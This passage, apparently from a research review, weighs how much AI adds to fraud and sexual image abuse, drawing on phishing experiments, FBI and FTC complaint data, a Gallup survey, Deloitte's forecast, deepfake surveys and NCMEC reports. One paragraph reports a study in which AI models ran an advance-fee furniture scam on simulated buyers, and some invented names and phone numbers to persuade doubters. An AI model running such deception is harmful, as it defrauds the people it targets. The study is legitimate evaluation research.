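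Detection results also go out of date quickly. The deepfakes in the Warren experiment date from 2020 and took a professional actor to make. By 2022, people's accuracy at telling synthetic faces from real ones was already close to chance, and they rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy. Those findings come from a study by Nightingale and Farid, which *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites in its review of image generators. Once people are guessing, a better generator cannot make a single portrait much harder to detect.

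Since then, generators have progressed in other abilities a fraudster may need. Wu and colleagues describe generators that can write legible text in several languages, keep the same person recognisable across many pictures, and correct one part of an image on request. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference pictures and can keep five people consistent, while Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image 2.1 accepts up to ten pictures. These are the developers' descriptions, and Wu and colleagues point out that they do not show how reliably the tools work.

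A romance scammer could now generate consistent pictures of an invented person on holiday and at family dinners. Before, the scammer would have stolen a real person's photographs, which a suspicious victim might trace with an image search. The new generators may therefore deceive people whom stolen photographs would not have. The gain is less obvious for a fake invoice or payment confirmation, because anyone with basic editing software could already change the name and amount on a real one. The size of the gain is unknown in both cases. Wu and colleagues found no public data showing how often people misuse the current generators.

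### From a click to a loss

After clicking, the victim of a real scam still has to enter a password or send money, and the payment has to go through. A retired physician aged 85 who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's experiment had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. If victims were counted by clicks, he would have been counted both times.

A rise in clicks may therefore overstate the rise in losses. Suppose a generic email brings 40 clicks per 1,000, and 20% of the people who click then pay, which makes eight victims. A personalised email brings 100 clicks. If the 60 additional people are more cautious and only 10% of them pay, there are six more victims, for a total of 14. Clicks have risen by 150%, but victims by only 75%. Clicks could also understate the rise in losses, if an email that mentions someone's real colleagues makes them less suspicious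 of the request for money that follows. To find out, researchers would have to follow people beyond the click, as Gressel and colleagues did with the app.

Spam filters complicate the comparison because they can block an email before anyone sees it. Heiding and colleagues had to rewrite their generic email because email programs recognised text or links from earlier spam. Czybik and colleagues had the university exempt their emails from its filter, but this made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tried it. Filters do stop many copied templates, though, and AI can word every email differently. If a filter blocked half of a scammer's template emails and none of the AI-written ones, AI-written emails that got twice as many clicks per email delivered would get four times as many per email sent.

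Email filters can use AI too. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 363 phishing emails, and it flagged 97.25% of them. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in ten, which is too many for any office, would still have a 15% chance of blocking none of the 18. It is hard to say how much of the advantage these filters would remove until somebody tests them on ordinary mail.

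Volunteers may behave differently from victims. The German university warned its staff a week before the phishing began, and Czybik and colleagues cite another experiment in which people clicked more when they had no warning. The university's click rates are therefore probably too low for people who haven't been warned. Participants in the 2024 experiment may have been more willing to click because they were expecting emails from strangers. If such an effect changes click rates by the same proportion for every type of email, the ratio between AI and human emails stays the same, but the difference in percentage points changes. For example, if a warning halves both rates, 10% against 4% becomes 5% against 2%, and an estimate of additional victims will be half what it should be.

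Ethical rules limit this research most, and some researchers avoid deceiving targets at all. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated how suspicious AI-written and real phishing emails seemed, because sending personalised attacks to their intended targets would have raised serious ethical concerns. Ratings are safer to collect, but people judging an email pay more attention to it than they would when clearing an inbox.

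Experiments on people also take so long that the models are out of date by the time the results appear. The emails and conversations described above came from models released in 2025 or earlier. Researchers can test newer models quickly if they replace the human targets with AI. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten recent models act as a seller who offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. Each model also played the buyer. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%).

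That percentage is not an estimate of p, because Squire's instructions told every buyer to want the furniture and specified what would persuade them to pay. The result also depends on the mix of buyers. Three of the four types paid in about nine out of ten conversations in which the seller attempted the scam, while the most guarded type paid in 21%. The experiment shows which models will run a scam when asked, and that some will invent a name and telephone number to persuade a doubtful buyer. Measuring how often that would work on people requires data from people.

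## What fraud complaints and victim surveys can show

Complaints to the authorities and victim surveys record money that people lost, whereas experiments on deception usually end with a click or an installed app. For 2025, both the complaints and the surveys include figures on AI.

### The FBI's first count of AI-related complaints

The Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) is the FBI's service for reporting online crime. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* is the first to count complaints related to AI. Of the 1,008,597 complaints, 22,364 (about 2%) were related to AI, and they accounted for $893 million (about 4%) of the $20.877 billion in reported losses.

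| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of that type | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | 2.0% |
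| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7 million | 0.9% |

Investment scams make up 71% of the AI-related losses. In distress calls, a caller poses as a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice. These calls are among the best-known uses of AI in fraud, but they cost victims just over $5 million, less than 1% of the AI-related losses. The FBI's full breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the AI-related complaints and $799 million of the losses, so the figures in the table may be too low.

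The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Most of that gap probably comes from the mix of crimes. Investment scams take large sums with or without AI, and they make up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Among investment scams alone, the averages are closer, at about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $119,000 for all complaints. For romance and confidence scams, the average is lower for AI-related complaints, at $30,000 compared with $40,000 overall.

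The FBI applies the label when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to" AI. Nobody has to establish that the offender used AI, and the report does not explain how staff find the references. A complaint that describes a cloned voice would get the label. So would one from someone who put money into a fake "AI trading robot" that contained no AI, or who mentioned asking ChatGPT whether the investment was genuine. A complaint from a victim who spent weeks reading messages written by a language model would not get it unless the victim suspected that AI was involved. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* nevertheless describes the $632 million as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud.

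### A survey that includes people who never complained

Gallup surveyed a representative sample of 5,173 US adults in January and February 2026 for *United States of Scams* (2026). Six per cent had personally lost money to a scam in 2025. Gallup estimates from the answers that about 15 million adults lost a total of $68 billion. Victims had reported only 13% of the scams to federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Respondents said 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake.

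A few very large losses strongly affect the $68 billion estimate. Half of the scams cost $500 or less, but the average personal loss was $4,371. Gallup's 95% confidence interval for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. The 12% comes from 472 people who had been scammed or lived with somebody who had, so sampling error alone could put the share anywhere from about 9% to 15%.

The Stop Scams Alliance assembled the funders: JPMorganChase, the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, the American Bankers Association Foundation, AT&T, Checkr.org, Feedzai, Match Group, Meta, Navy Federal Credit Union, Netcraft, Somos and an industry working group on messaging abuse. Banks, telephone companies and social platforms all have an interest in who is blamed for scams, but it is unclear which way that would push the AI figure. Gallup publishes the questions behind its loss estimate and states that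 the findings are its own.

### Why one share is 12% and the other 2%

IC3 complaints include data breaches, ransomware and threats, while Gallup asked only about people who had been tricked out of money by a scammer. The FBI classes 452,868 of the IC3 complaints as cyber-enabled fraud. Even if every AI-related complaint belonged to that group, the AI share would rise only to 4.9%, so the difference in coverage can't explain most of the gap.

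Gallup's and the FBI's figures likely differ in part because they collect information differently. Gallup asked respondents directly whether the scam had included AI or a deepfake, and some may have said yes because they suspected it. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related only if AI comes up in it, and someone trying to recover their savings may have no reason to mention it.

People who complain to the authorities also tend to have lost more than other victims. Victims reported 20% of scams costing $2,000 or more to the FTC or federal law enforcement, but only 3% of those costing less than $125. If AI is common in small frauds, such as fake online shops with generated product pictures, most of its use will be missing from the FBI's data. Gallup does not break down its AI figure by the size of the loss, so this explanation remains a guess.

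### What victims can detect

Both shares depend on what victims notice. Let a be the true share of scams that use AI, d the share of those in which the victim notices it, and f the share of the remaining scams in which the victim wrongly suspects it. The share of victims who report AI is then:

r = a × d + (1 − a) × f

Gallup's 12% is consistent with very different rates of AI use in scams. Suppose half of all scams use AI, victims notice it in 20% of them, and they wrongly suspect it in 4% of the others. The reported share is 10% plus 2%, or 12%. Now suppose only 5% of scams use AI, victims notice it in half of them, and they wrongly suspect it in 10% of the others. The reported share is 2.5% plus 9.5%, also 12%. Neither Gallup nor the FBI measured how often victims notice AI or how often they wrongly suspect it.

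For text, d is probably low. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. Those victims could hardly have noticed that a language model had helped write the messages. The FBI attributes these scams largely to Southeast Asian syndicates, and workers in those syndicates told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT every day. Yet only 6% of investment complaints mention AI.

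Victims may wrongly suspect AI more often when a scam involves a voice. A grandmother who sends money to a caller posing as her grandson, then phones him, learns that the caller was an impostor. She doesn't learn whether the impostor cloned his voice or just sobbed over a bad line. If she has recently read about voice cloning, she may assume the voice was cloned.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is plausible as a measure of how much fraud involves AI, because so much AI-written text goes unnoticed. But AI did not necessarily add at least $893 million to losses, since many of the victims would have lost money to a scam without it. The FBI's own argument for an undercount is also weak. The FBI compares $632 million in AI-related investment losses with more than $8 billion in all investment losses and concludes that many victims do not realise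 AI may be involved, but the same gap would exist if most of the scammers had not used AI.

### What can be inferred from 12% and $68 billion

The simplest calculation is 12% of $68 billion, or about $8.2 billion. It assumes that victims identify AI correctly, that AI scams cost victims as much on average as other scams, and that the 12%, which includes scams on other household members, also applies to the personal losses used to calculate the $68 billion. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

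| Assumption changed | Losses in scams that used AI |
|---|---|
| None | $8.2 billion |
| Total losses are at either end of Gallup's interval | $4.0 billion or $13.7 billion |
| Scams with AI cost half as much as others | $4.3 billion |
| Scams with AI cost twice as much as others | $14.6 billion |
| The true AI share is 5% | $3.4 billion |
| The true AI share is 50% | $34 billion |

All of these are estimates of losses in scams that used AI. Marginal harm is the fraction of those losses that would not have occurred without AI. If that fraction were a quarter, the marginal harm in the $8.2 billion estimate would be about $2 billion, and if it were three quarters, about $6.1 billion. Neither the survey nor the complaints contain information about this fraction.

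A better estimate of the share of scams that use AI would not be enough to measure the marginal harm, which also depends on how much of the losses AI added. The marginal harm would be $3.4 billion whether half of scams used AI and a tenth of their losses were additional, or 5% used AI and all of their losses were additional.

The calculation also leaves out losses that AI prevented. For example, JPMorgan uses language models to look for signs of email fraud, according to the consulting firm Deloitte. But a dollar figure understates the harm because it excludes distress. In Gallup's survey, 73% of people in affected households reported harm to their mental health or wellbeing.

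The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion and describes the category as newly measured. The advocacy group estimates that total losses are about 7.1 times those reported to the FBI. Multiplying the FBI's $893 million in AI-related losses by 7.1 gives $6.3 billion, so the figure appears to be the FBI's count adjusted for under-reporting. If so, it has all the weaknesses of the FBI's AI label. The multiplier may also be too large for these cases, because AI-related complaints involve larger losses than average and Gallup found that victims are more likely to report large losses.

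### Losses were rising before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The losses that people reported to the FBI had already risen from about $1 billion in 2015 to $4.2 billion in 2020 and $10.3 billion in 2022.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
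| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Losses grew more slowly in percentage terms after ChatGPT appeared, but this does not show that AI reduced fraud, because the estimated effect depends on how the earlier trend would have continued. Losses grew by about 57% a year between 2020 and 2022. At that rate they would have reached $39.6 billion in 2025, nearly twice the actual figure, which would imply that AI prevented $19 billion of losses that year. If they had instead kept rising by about $3 billion a year, they would have reached $19.5 billion, which is $1.4 billion less than the actual figure and would imply that AI added that amount. The pandemic years of 2020 and 2021 are also a poor guide to a normal trend.

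Losses reported to IC3 have grown since 2020 mainly because the average loss per complaint rose, from about $5,300 to $20,700 in 2025. The number of complaints rose 27% over the same period. Complaints about phishing, where text generators might seem most useful, fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, although the losses reported in them rose.

Fraud losses reported to the FTC also rose, by about 25% from 2024 to about $16 billion in 2025 (FTC, 2026). PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* covers the longer rise. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an FTC official attributes the latest increase partly to a sharp rise in losses of $100,000 or more. The FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies, so its total overlaps with the FBI's and the two should not be added together.

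In 2024 the number of fraud reports to the FTC was stable, but the share of people reporting a fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. More convincing AI scams could explain this by raising the success rate, p. A change in reporting could also explain it, because the FTC only learns of attempts that somebody reports. If people who spot a scam text now delete it without telling anyone, the share of reports with a loss will rise even if scammers are no more successful.

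In Australia, combined reported scam losses fell while the same AI tools were available, from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre. The centre opened in 2023 as part of a wider campaign against scams. The figures show that reported losses can fall as AI spreads, although AI may have kept them from falling further.

### Cryptocurrency and faster payments

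Cryptocurrency is one of the main rival explanations for the American increase. It lets a victim send a large sum abroad in minutes, and no bank can reverse the payment. The FBI links $11.4 billion of the 2025 losses to cryptocurrency, more than half of the total. These losses were about $2 billion, or 22%, higher than in 2024, which accounts for nearly half of the growth in all losses.

The cryptocurrency label has the same weakness as the AI label, because a complaint only has to mention virtual currency to receive it. The two labels also overlap. Losses with both labels total $659 million in one FBI table and $742 million in another, or 74% to 83% of all AI-related losses. A scammer might use ChatGPT to win a victim's trust and cryptocurrency to take the money. If a scam needed both, an analyst cannot divide the loss neatly between them.

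Fast bank transfers and payment apps could have a similar effect. In Gallup's survey, 42% of victims who sent the money themselves used a payment app, more than used any other method. Banks can sometimes stop a slower payment. In 3,900 cases in 2025, the FBI's recovery team helped freeze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal. There is less time to freeze the money when a transfer arrives in seconds and the thief moves it on a minute later. These figures cover a single year, so they cannot show how much of the growth in losses comes from faster payments.

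Some of the growth may come from increased reporting. When the FBI warns people that a scammer is deceiving them, some will file a complaint they would not otherwise have filed. The FBI estimates that these warnings also prevented about $226 million in losses in 2025.

### Checking the $40 billion forecast

Articles about AI fraud often quote Deloitte's 2024 forecast that generative AI "could enable fraud losses to reach" $40 billion in the United States by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Auto Finance News reports this as a forecast of "losses tied to gen AI".

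The starting figure in Deloitte's forecast cannot be AI losses, because the FBI's total for all internet crime in 2023 was $12.5 billion. Satish Lalchand, who co-wrote the forecast, gives $12.5 billion as the country's fraud losses in Equipment Finance News' *Under attack* (2025). A chart in the Korean edition, *생성형AI로 증폭되는 은행업계 딥페이크와 금융사기 위험*, shows losses excluding AI-based fraud as a separate series, alongside conservative, base and aggressive scenarios for AI. Subtracting that series from a scenario would give the closest thing to a forecast of the harm AI adds, but Deloitte does not state the difference as a number.

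Deloitte's $40 billion figure does not seem to be its central forecast either. The Daily Hodl (2024), a cryptocurrency news site, gives the base case as $30 billion, and Deloitte's conclusion says "as much as" $40 billion. The stated growth rate of 32% a year is also slightly too low, since growing from $12.3 billion to $40 billion in four years takes 34%.

To make the forecast, Deloitte scored each of the FBI's 26 types of fraud for exposure to generative AI, then assigned growth rates under the three scenarios. It drew on past trends and its own specialists' judgement. Deloitte therefore assumed AI's effect on fraud, and the forecast is not evidence of that effect.

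Total losses are so far roughly on course for $30 billion to $40 billion. The FBI recorded $20.9 billion in 2025, and steady growth would have put losses that year at about $19 billion to reach the lower figure or $22 billion to reach the higher one. This does not confirm that AI is the cause, because losses were growing faster than either path requires before ChatGPT.

Business email compromise is a better test, because Deloitte singled it out as especially vulnerable to generative AI. In Deloitte's aggressive scenario, losses from AI-enabled email fraud reach $11.5 billion by 2027, compared with $2.7 billion from all business email fraud in 2022. Growth at a constant annual rate between those figures would have brought losses to about $6.4 billion in 2025. The FBI recorded $3.0 billion that year, only 3% more than in 2023.

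## Counting victims of image abuse and harassment

Fraud victims can usually say how much money they lost. Image abuse has no comparable measure, so researchers count victims, and the result depends heavily on what they ask. Questions about altered sexual images in general cover images made with Photoshop as well as AI, so the answers can serve as a baseline, while questions only about deepfakes leave out fakes made by hand.

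### Altered images in 2019 and 2023

*Deepfakes and digitally altered imagery abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2022) reports on a 2019 survey in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, conducted when face-swap software existed but today's image generators did not. According to *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), 14.1% of respondents had been victims of deepfakes or other digitally altered sexual images. Of all respondents, 11.3% reported that someone had made such an image of them, 10.4% that someone had shared one, and 10.1% that someone had threatened to share one. These percentages add up to more than twice 14.1%, so most victims had suffered more than one form of abuse.

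Altered images were therefore a common form of abuse before generative AI became widespread, though not the only one. Powell, Scott and colleagues found in *A multi-country study of image-based sexual abuse* that 37.7% of 6,109 people in the same three countries had suffered some kind of image abuse since age 16.

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports a survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, conducted in mid-2023, less than a year after the release of Stable Diffusion. The survey covered five experiences since the age of 18, and 22.6% of respondents reported at least one. Of all respondents, 14.2% said someone had photographed or filmed them without permission, 9.7% said someone had stolen a sexual image from them, 12.3% said someone had shared a sexual image of them, and 14.5% said someone had threatened to share one.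 The fifth experience, reported by 8.0%, was having their face or body digitally altered to show them nude or in a sexual way.

The figures of 11.3% in 2019 and 8.0% in 2023 come from surveys of different populations, so the drop does not mean that fewer people were making altered images. Only Australia took part in both surveys. The first covered people aged 16 to 64, while the second had no upper age limit, and older people report less abuse. In 2023, about a third of respondents under 35 reported at least one of the five experiences, compared with 13.5% of those aged 65 and over. The averages also give more weight to populous countries. In seven of the ten countries, fewer than 19% reported any abuse, but high rates in the United States and Mexico raise the average to 22.6%.

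Both surveys measure prevalence, the share of people who have ever been victims, which changes slowly. Marginal harm depends on incidence, the number of new victims in a given period. Suppose 8% of adults have been victims of altered images and another 0.5% become victims each year. If a new nudify service doubled the yearly figure to 1%, prevalence after a year would be 9% instead of 8.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the 8.0% estimate runs from 7.3% to 8.7%, so a survey of nearly 17,000 people could miss the doubling.

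Image abuse may also have been increasing before AI had much effect. In the 2023 survey, 14.0% of Americans said someone had shared a sexual image of them without permission, compared with 8.0% in an earlier American study. In Australia the figure was 15.9%, up from 11.0%. Umbach and colleagues suggest that people's greater use of technology during the pandemic contributed, but warn that differences in method make these comparisons uncertain. Still, assuming that the number of victims would have stayed level without AI could overstate AI's effect.

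### One group of respondents, three rates

A second paper on the 2023 survey, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* by Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), is about "deepfake pornography". Its rates are much lower, although the respondents are the same.

| What had happened to the respondent since the age of 18 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Any of the five kinds of image abuse | 22.6% |
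| Someone made a digitally altered sexual image of them | 8.0% |
| Someone made a deepfake sexual video of them | 1.2% |

The last figure is so low partly because of the order of the questions. The researchers asked people who had reported an altered image whether it was a video, and asked whether it was a deepfake only if they said yes. A still photograph from a nudify service therefore could not count, even if it was obviously made with AI. Respondents could also answer that they did not know, and only 28.1% of respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography before the survey.

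Dividing 1.2% by 8.0%, which gives 15%, does not show how often offenders used AI, because the other 85% of cases includes still images made with AI and videos whose origin the victim did not know, as well as material edited by hand. If sharing and threats are included, 2.2% of respondents were victims of deepfake videos. A journalist could cite the same survey to report that more than one adult in five is a victim, or that about one in 45 is.

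Asking offenders avoids part of this problem, because they know which tools they used. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a later survey by Umbach and other researchers of 7,231 adults in Australia, the UK and the United States. Of those surveyed, 3.2% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share AI-made sexual images without consent. Another 1.4% admitted to doing so with images altered without AI, and 0.5% were unsure. By this measure, AI has become the more common way to alter such images.

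The increase since 2023 is harder to establish. In the ten-country survey, 2.6% of Americans and 2.4% of Australians admitted to abuse with deepfake videos. In the later survey, which covered AI-made images of any kind, including photographs and videos, the rates were 2.6% for Americans and 3.5% for Australians. The broader question should have raised the rates even if behaviour had not changed, yet the American rate stayed the same. The two surveys used different panels, and people may have become less willing to admit to an offence that many countries have since outlawed or publicised.

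### What children report about themselves and their friends

The largest recent figure for children comes from a study in 11 countries by UNICEF, Interpol and the anti-exploitation network ECPAT. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reports that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, 1 child in 25 was affected.

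The figure of 1.2 million victims is an estimate, which the researchers made by surveying about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country and scaling up the results with population data. With 1,000 respondents, a rate of 4% has a margin of error of at least 1.2 percentage points either way. But the samples cover nearly the whole of each country, and asking about a single year brings the result much closer to incidence than asking about a lifetime. Repeating the survey could show whether the rate was rising. The published figure covers only deepfakes and a single year, so it cannot show how many of these children would have been victims of other kinds of image abuse without AI.

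Some surveys ask children about their peers. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites a 2024 report from the child-protection organisation Thorn in which one in ten minors knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. A whole class can hear about one case, so this figure does not mean that one child in ten was an offender or a victim. If 20 children knew about each case and no child knew of more than one, a 10% awareness rate would correspond to one case per 200 children.

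### Australia in 2021 and 2026

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from two Australian surveys. *Online sexual victimisation of children and young people in Australia* (2024), published by the online safety regulator eSafety, reports a 2021 survey of 3,500 people aged 16 to 24 about online sexual victimisation before they turned 18. Researchers asked them, among other things, whether anyone had used the internet or a phone to share sexual images of them without consent. In March and April 2026, Cubitt, Logos and colleagues asked 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 the same question for *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (2026). They then asked those who said yes whether any incident had involved AI.

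| | Victims, 2021 survey | Victims, 2026 survey | 2026, with AI | 2026, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.6% | 6.4% | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| Girls | 10.9% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Boys | 3.8% | 5.0% | 1.9% | 3.1% |

The last two columns are based on the share of victims who said AI was involved, which was 26.0% overall, 19.7% among girls and 37.5% among boys.

AI was involved in a quarter of the cases, but the overall rate did not rise. Allowing for sampling error in both surveys, the change was between a fall of about 2.6 percentage points and a rise of about 0.2. Taken at face value, this is hard to reconcile with AI having doubled the number of teenagers whose sexual images other people share.

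AI could still have added victims if the older kinds of abuse were declining for other reasons. If none of the AI cases would have happened otherwise, the 2026 rate without AI would have been 4.7%, and the marginal harm would be 1.7% of teenagers, or about one in 60. If all of them would have happened anyway, with a real photograph or a manual fake, AI added no victims.

The 2026 survey may also have found fewer cases than the 2021 survey would have. Some of its respondents were only 16 and could still become victims before turning 18. Cubitt and colleagues recruited through an online panel, and fewer than 5% of the people they invited ended up in the sample. The share of respondents who said that an adult had asked them online for sexual talk or images also fell, from 17.7% to 11.3%. That fall may be real, or the second survey may have missed more cases. If it missed image sharing to the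 same degree, the comparable figure for 2026 would be about 10.0% instead of 6.4%, which would be a rise since 2021 rather than a fall.

The question covered only sharing, so it missed fakes that the offender kept or used only as a threat. Somebody whose classmates passed round a nudified photograph of her might also have answered no because the body was not hers, and would then never have been asked about AI. The AI question, however, covered changed voices and chatbots as well as images. Cubitt and colleagues counted people who were unsure whether AI was involved as cases without it, so the AI share is more likely to be too low.

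The higher AI share among boys is surprising, since most sexual deepfakes on public websites show women. The comparison is based on roughly 18 boys and 13 girls, but adult men also reported altered images more often than women in the ten-country survey (9.4% versus 6.6%). Umbach and colleagues suggest that extortion, which often targets men, may explain part of this difference, because an extortionist sends the fake to the victim and may never publish it.

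A woman may never find out that a fake image of her is circulating in a closed group, so no survey will count her. This probably happens more often with AI, because the offender needs only a public photograph and no contact with her. If so, the share of victims who know about the abuse has fallen as AI has spread, and surveys will tend to underestimate the increase in victims.

### What a CyberTipline report counts

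The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US service for reporting the sexual exploitation of children. American online companies must report any child sexual abuse material they become aware of. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the CyberTipline received 4,700 reports related to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

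Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, after scanning material collected to train AI models. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that people misread these reports because the reporting form had a single checkbox for generative AI. Companies ticked it both when a user had made an abusive image with AI and when they found an old photograph of abuse in training data. In the first half of 2025, Amazon sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with that box ticked. The New York Times described a flood of AI-generated images, but Amazon later said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated images.

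Many of Amazon's reports may not have involved abuse material. The company told reporters that its scan used an "over-inclusive threshold" and produced a high percentage of false positives, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026).

Without Amazon, NCMEC's categories for 2025 add up to about 330,000 reports. Other companies' training data accounts for 12,000 of these, and another 133,000 contain too little information to tell how anyone used AI. In 182,000, users possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material, and about 3,000 involve other uses, such as chatbots. The total without Amazon is still far higher than the total for 2024, so Amazon does not account for all of the growth. But the growth may reflect better detection as well as more abuse. OpenAI sent about 75,000 of the 105,000 reports that came from sources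 other than Amazon in the first half of 2025.

NCMEC also counts images and victims, and these numbers are very different.

| What NCMEC counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reports related to generative AI | 2025 | 1.5 million |
| Reports of users having, making or trying to make AI abuse material | 2025 | 182,000 |
| Images and videos that its staff classed as AI-generated | 2023–2025 | 158,000 |
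| Identified victims of AI-generated material | 2023–2025 | More than 275 |

One person can be the subject of several reports, so none of these figures is a count of offenders. The number of victims can't be worked out from the number of files either, because images of the same child can be submitted many times. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions over 20 years. The 275 includes only identified children, so the true number is certainly higher.

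In about 145,000 of the 182,000 reports, the user had applied AI to existing abuse material. The children in those pictures were already victims, so AI did not add to the number of victims. It may have made their situation worse, but that harm should be measured as severity.

NCMEC began tracking AI in 2023, so its AI series has no earlier baseline. Its count of all reports goes back much further, but the total is too large to show AI's effect. The 182,000 reports involving AI are less than 1% of the 21.3 million received in 2025. Legal changes can also obscure any trend. Companies' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, which NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes to a 2024 law that made such reports mandatory.

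The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, received 380% more reports containing confirmed AI abuse material in 2024 than in 2023, as Ó Ciardha and colleagues note. This figure counts only AI cases. A series that counts manual and AI forgeries together would be more useful. South Korea's support centre for victims of digital sex crimes, for example, counts edited and synthetic images under one label. Such a series could show whether requests for help began to rise faster once image generators spread, although publicity can also increase requests.

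### Why a known fake can still hurt

Counting every victim equally assumes that a fake does as much harm as a real photograph. Researchers have mostly studied public opinion, and do not seem to have tested this assumption by comparing victims of AI fakes, manual fakes and authentic images.

In the ten-country survey, respondents rated whether various acts should be crimes on a scale from –2 to 2. They rated sharing a real intimate image 0.27 points higher than sharing deepfake pornography of an ordinary person, and secretly filming someone 0.56 points higher than making a deepfake. People evidently see real images as somewhat worse, but they were judging what the law should punish, which may differ from how much victims suffer.

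Other experiments vary the victim or the circumstances. Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) showed 1,925 adults cases of deepfake abuse that differed in the victim's race and gender, and asked them about harm and blame. Henry, Beard and Given (*'It's still abuse'*, 2026) found that people's judgements depended on who the target was, their relationship to the offender and what the offender did with the image. Neither experiment establishes how much worse or better a fake is than a real photograph.

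A fake is likely to harm its victim even if nobody believes it. The victim loses control over how others see her body and cannot be sure of ever removing the picture from the internet. Classmates can use it to mock her whether or not they think it is real. *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (2026) argues that women are especially vulnerable because society already judges their sexuality more harshly, so a fabricated image can damage a woman's reputation and lead others to shun her. Participants in a 2021 American study, cited by Umbach and colleagues, considered posting deepfake pornography highly harmful even when it was labelled as fake.

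Realism therefore probably matters less for image abuse than for fraud. If a crude fake nude does 60% of the harm of a realistic one, making it realistic would raise the harm to the victim by about two thirds. A cloned voice that convinces nobody earns the scammer nothing, so making it realistic could turn a failed scam into a successful one. Realism still matters for image abuse when a victim has to convince an employer or a partner that she never posed for the picture.

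Whether total harm per teenager fell between the two Australian surveys depends on how severe the AI cases were compared with the others. If every case were equally harmful, total harm would have fallen along with the number of victims. For it to have stayed the same, the average AI case would have to do about 1.7 times as much harm as the average case without AI. That seems unlikely if the cases without AI involve real photographs, but more plausible if they involve crude edits.

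Severity also varies greatly among victims. In the ten-country survey, 61.4% of victims of any kind of image abuse reported at least one harm, and 33.4% reported damage to their mental health. Women reported more harm than men, while men were more likely to say they found the experience funny or flattering. Men also reported more altered images than women did, so a simple count of victims probably overstates men's share of the harm. Several victims said they suffered no effects because the offender never showed the image to anyone. Researchers could learn a good deal by comparing victims of real and altered images from the same survey, if they accounted for who the offender was and how widely the image had spread.

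### Extortion and harassment

In 2025 the FBI received 1,764 extortion complaints and 763 harassment or stalking complaints that mentioned AI, whether or not the offender had used it.

The evidence is better for sexual extortion, in which an offender threatens to publish an intimate image. Many offenders pose as a girl online, persuade a teenage boy to send a nude photograph and then demand money. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of financial sextortion reports by Thorn and NCMEC. Where the offender's tactics were clear, 11% of the reports involved a fabricated sexual image of the child. NCMEC received an average of 137 reports of financial sextortion a day in 2025, or about 50,000 for the year. If 11% still applied to all of them, about 5,500 would have involved fabricated images, but the share may have risen as nudify services spread.

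Wyss, Turk and colleagues (2026) explain in *Traces of Abuse* that an offender who fabricates an image no longer has to gain the victim's trust and obtain a real photograph, and can start with the threat. This saves time and leaves police with fewer messages from which to identify the offender. NCMEC has also seen cases in which a child refused to send a picture and the offender then made a fake one, so AI let the extortion continue when it would otherwise have failed.

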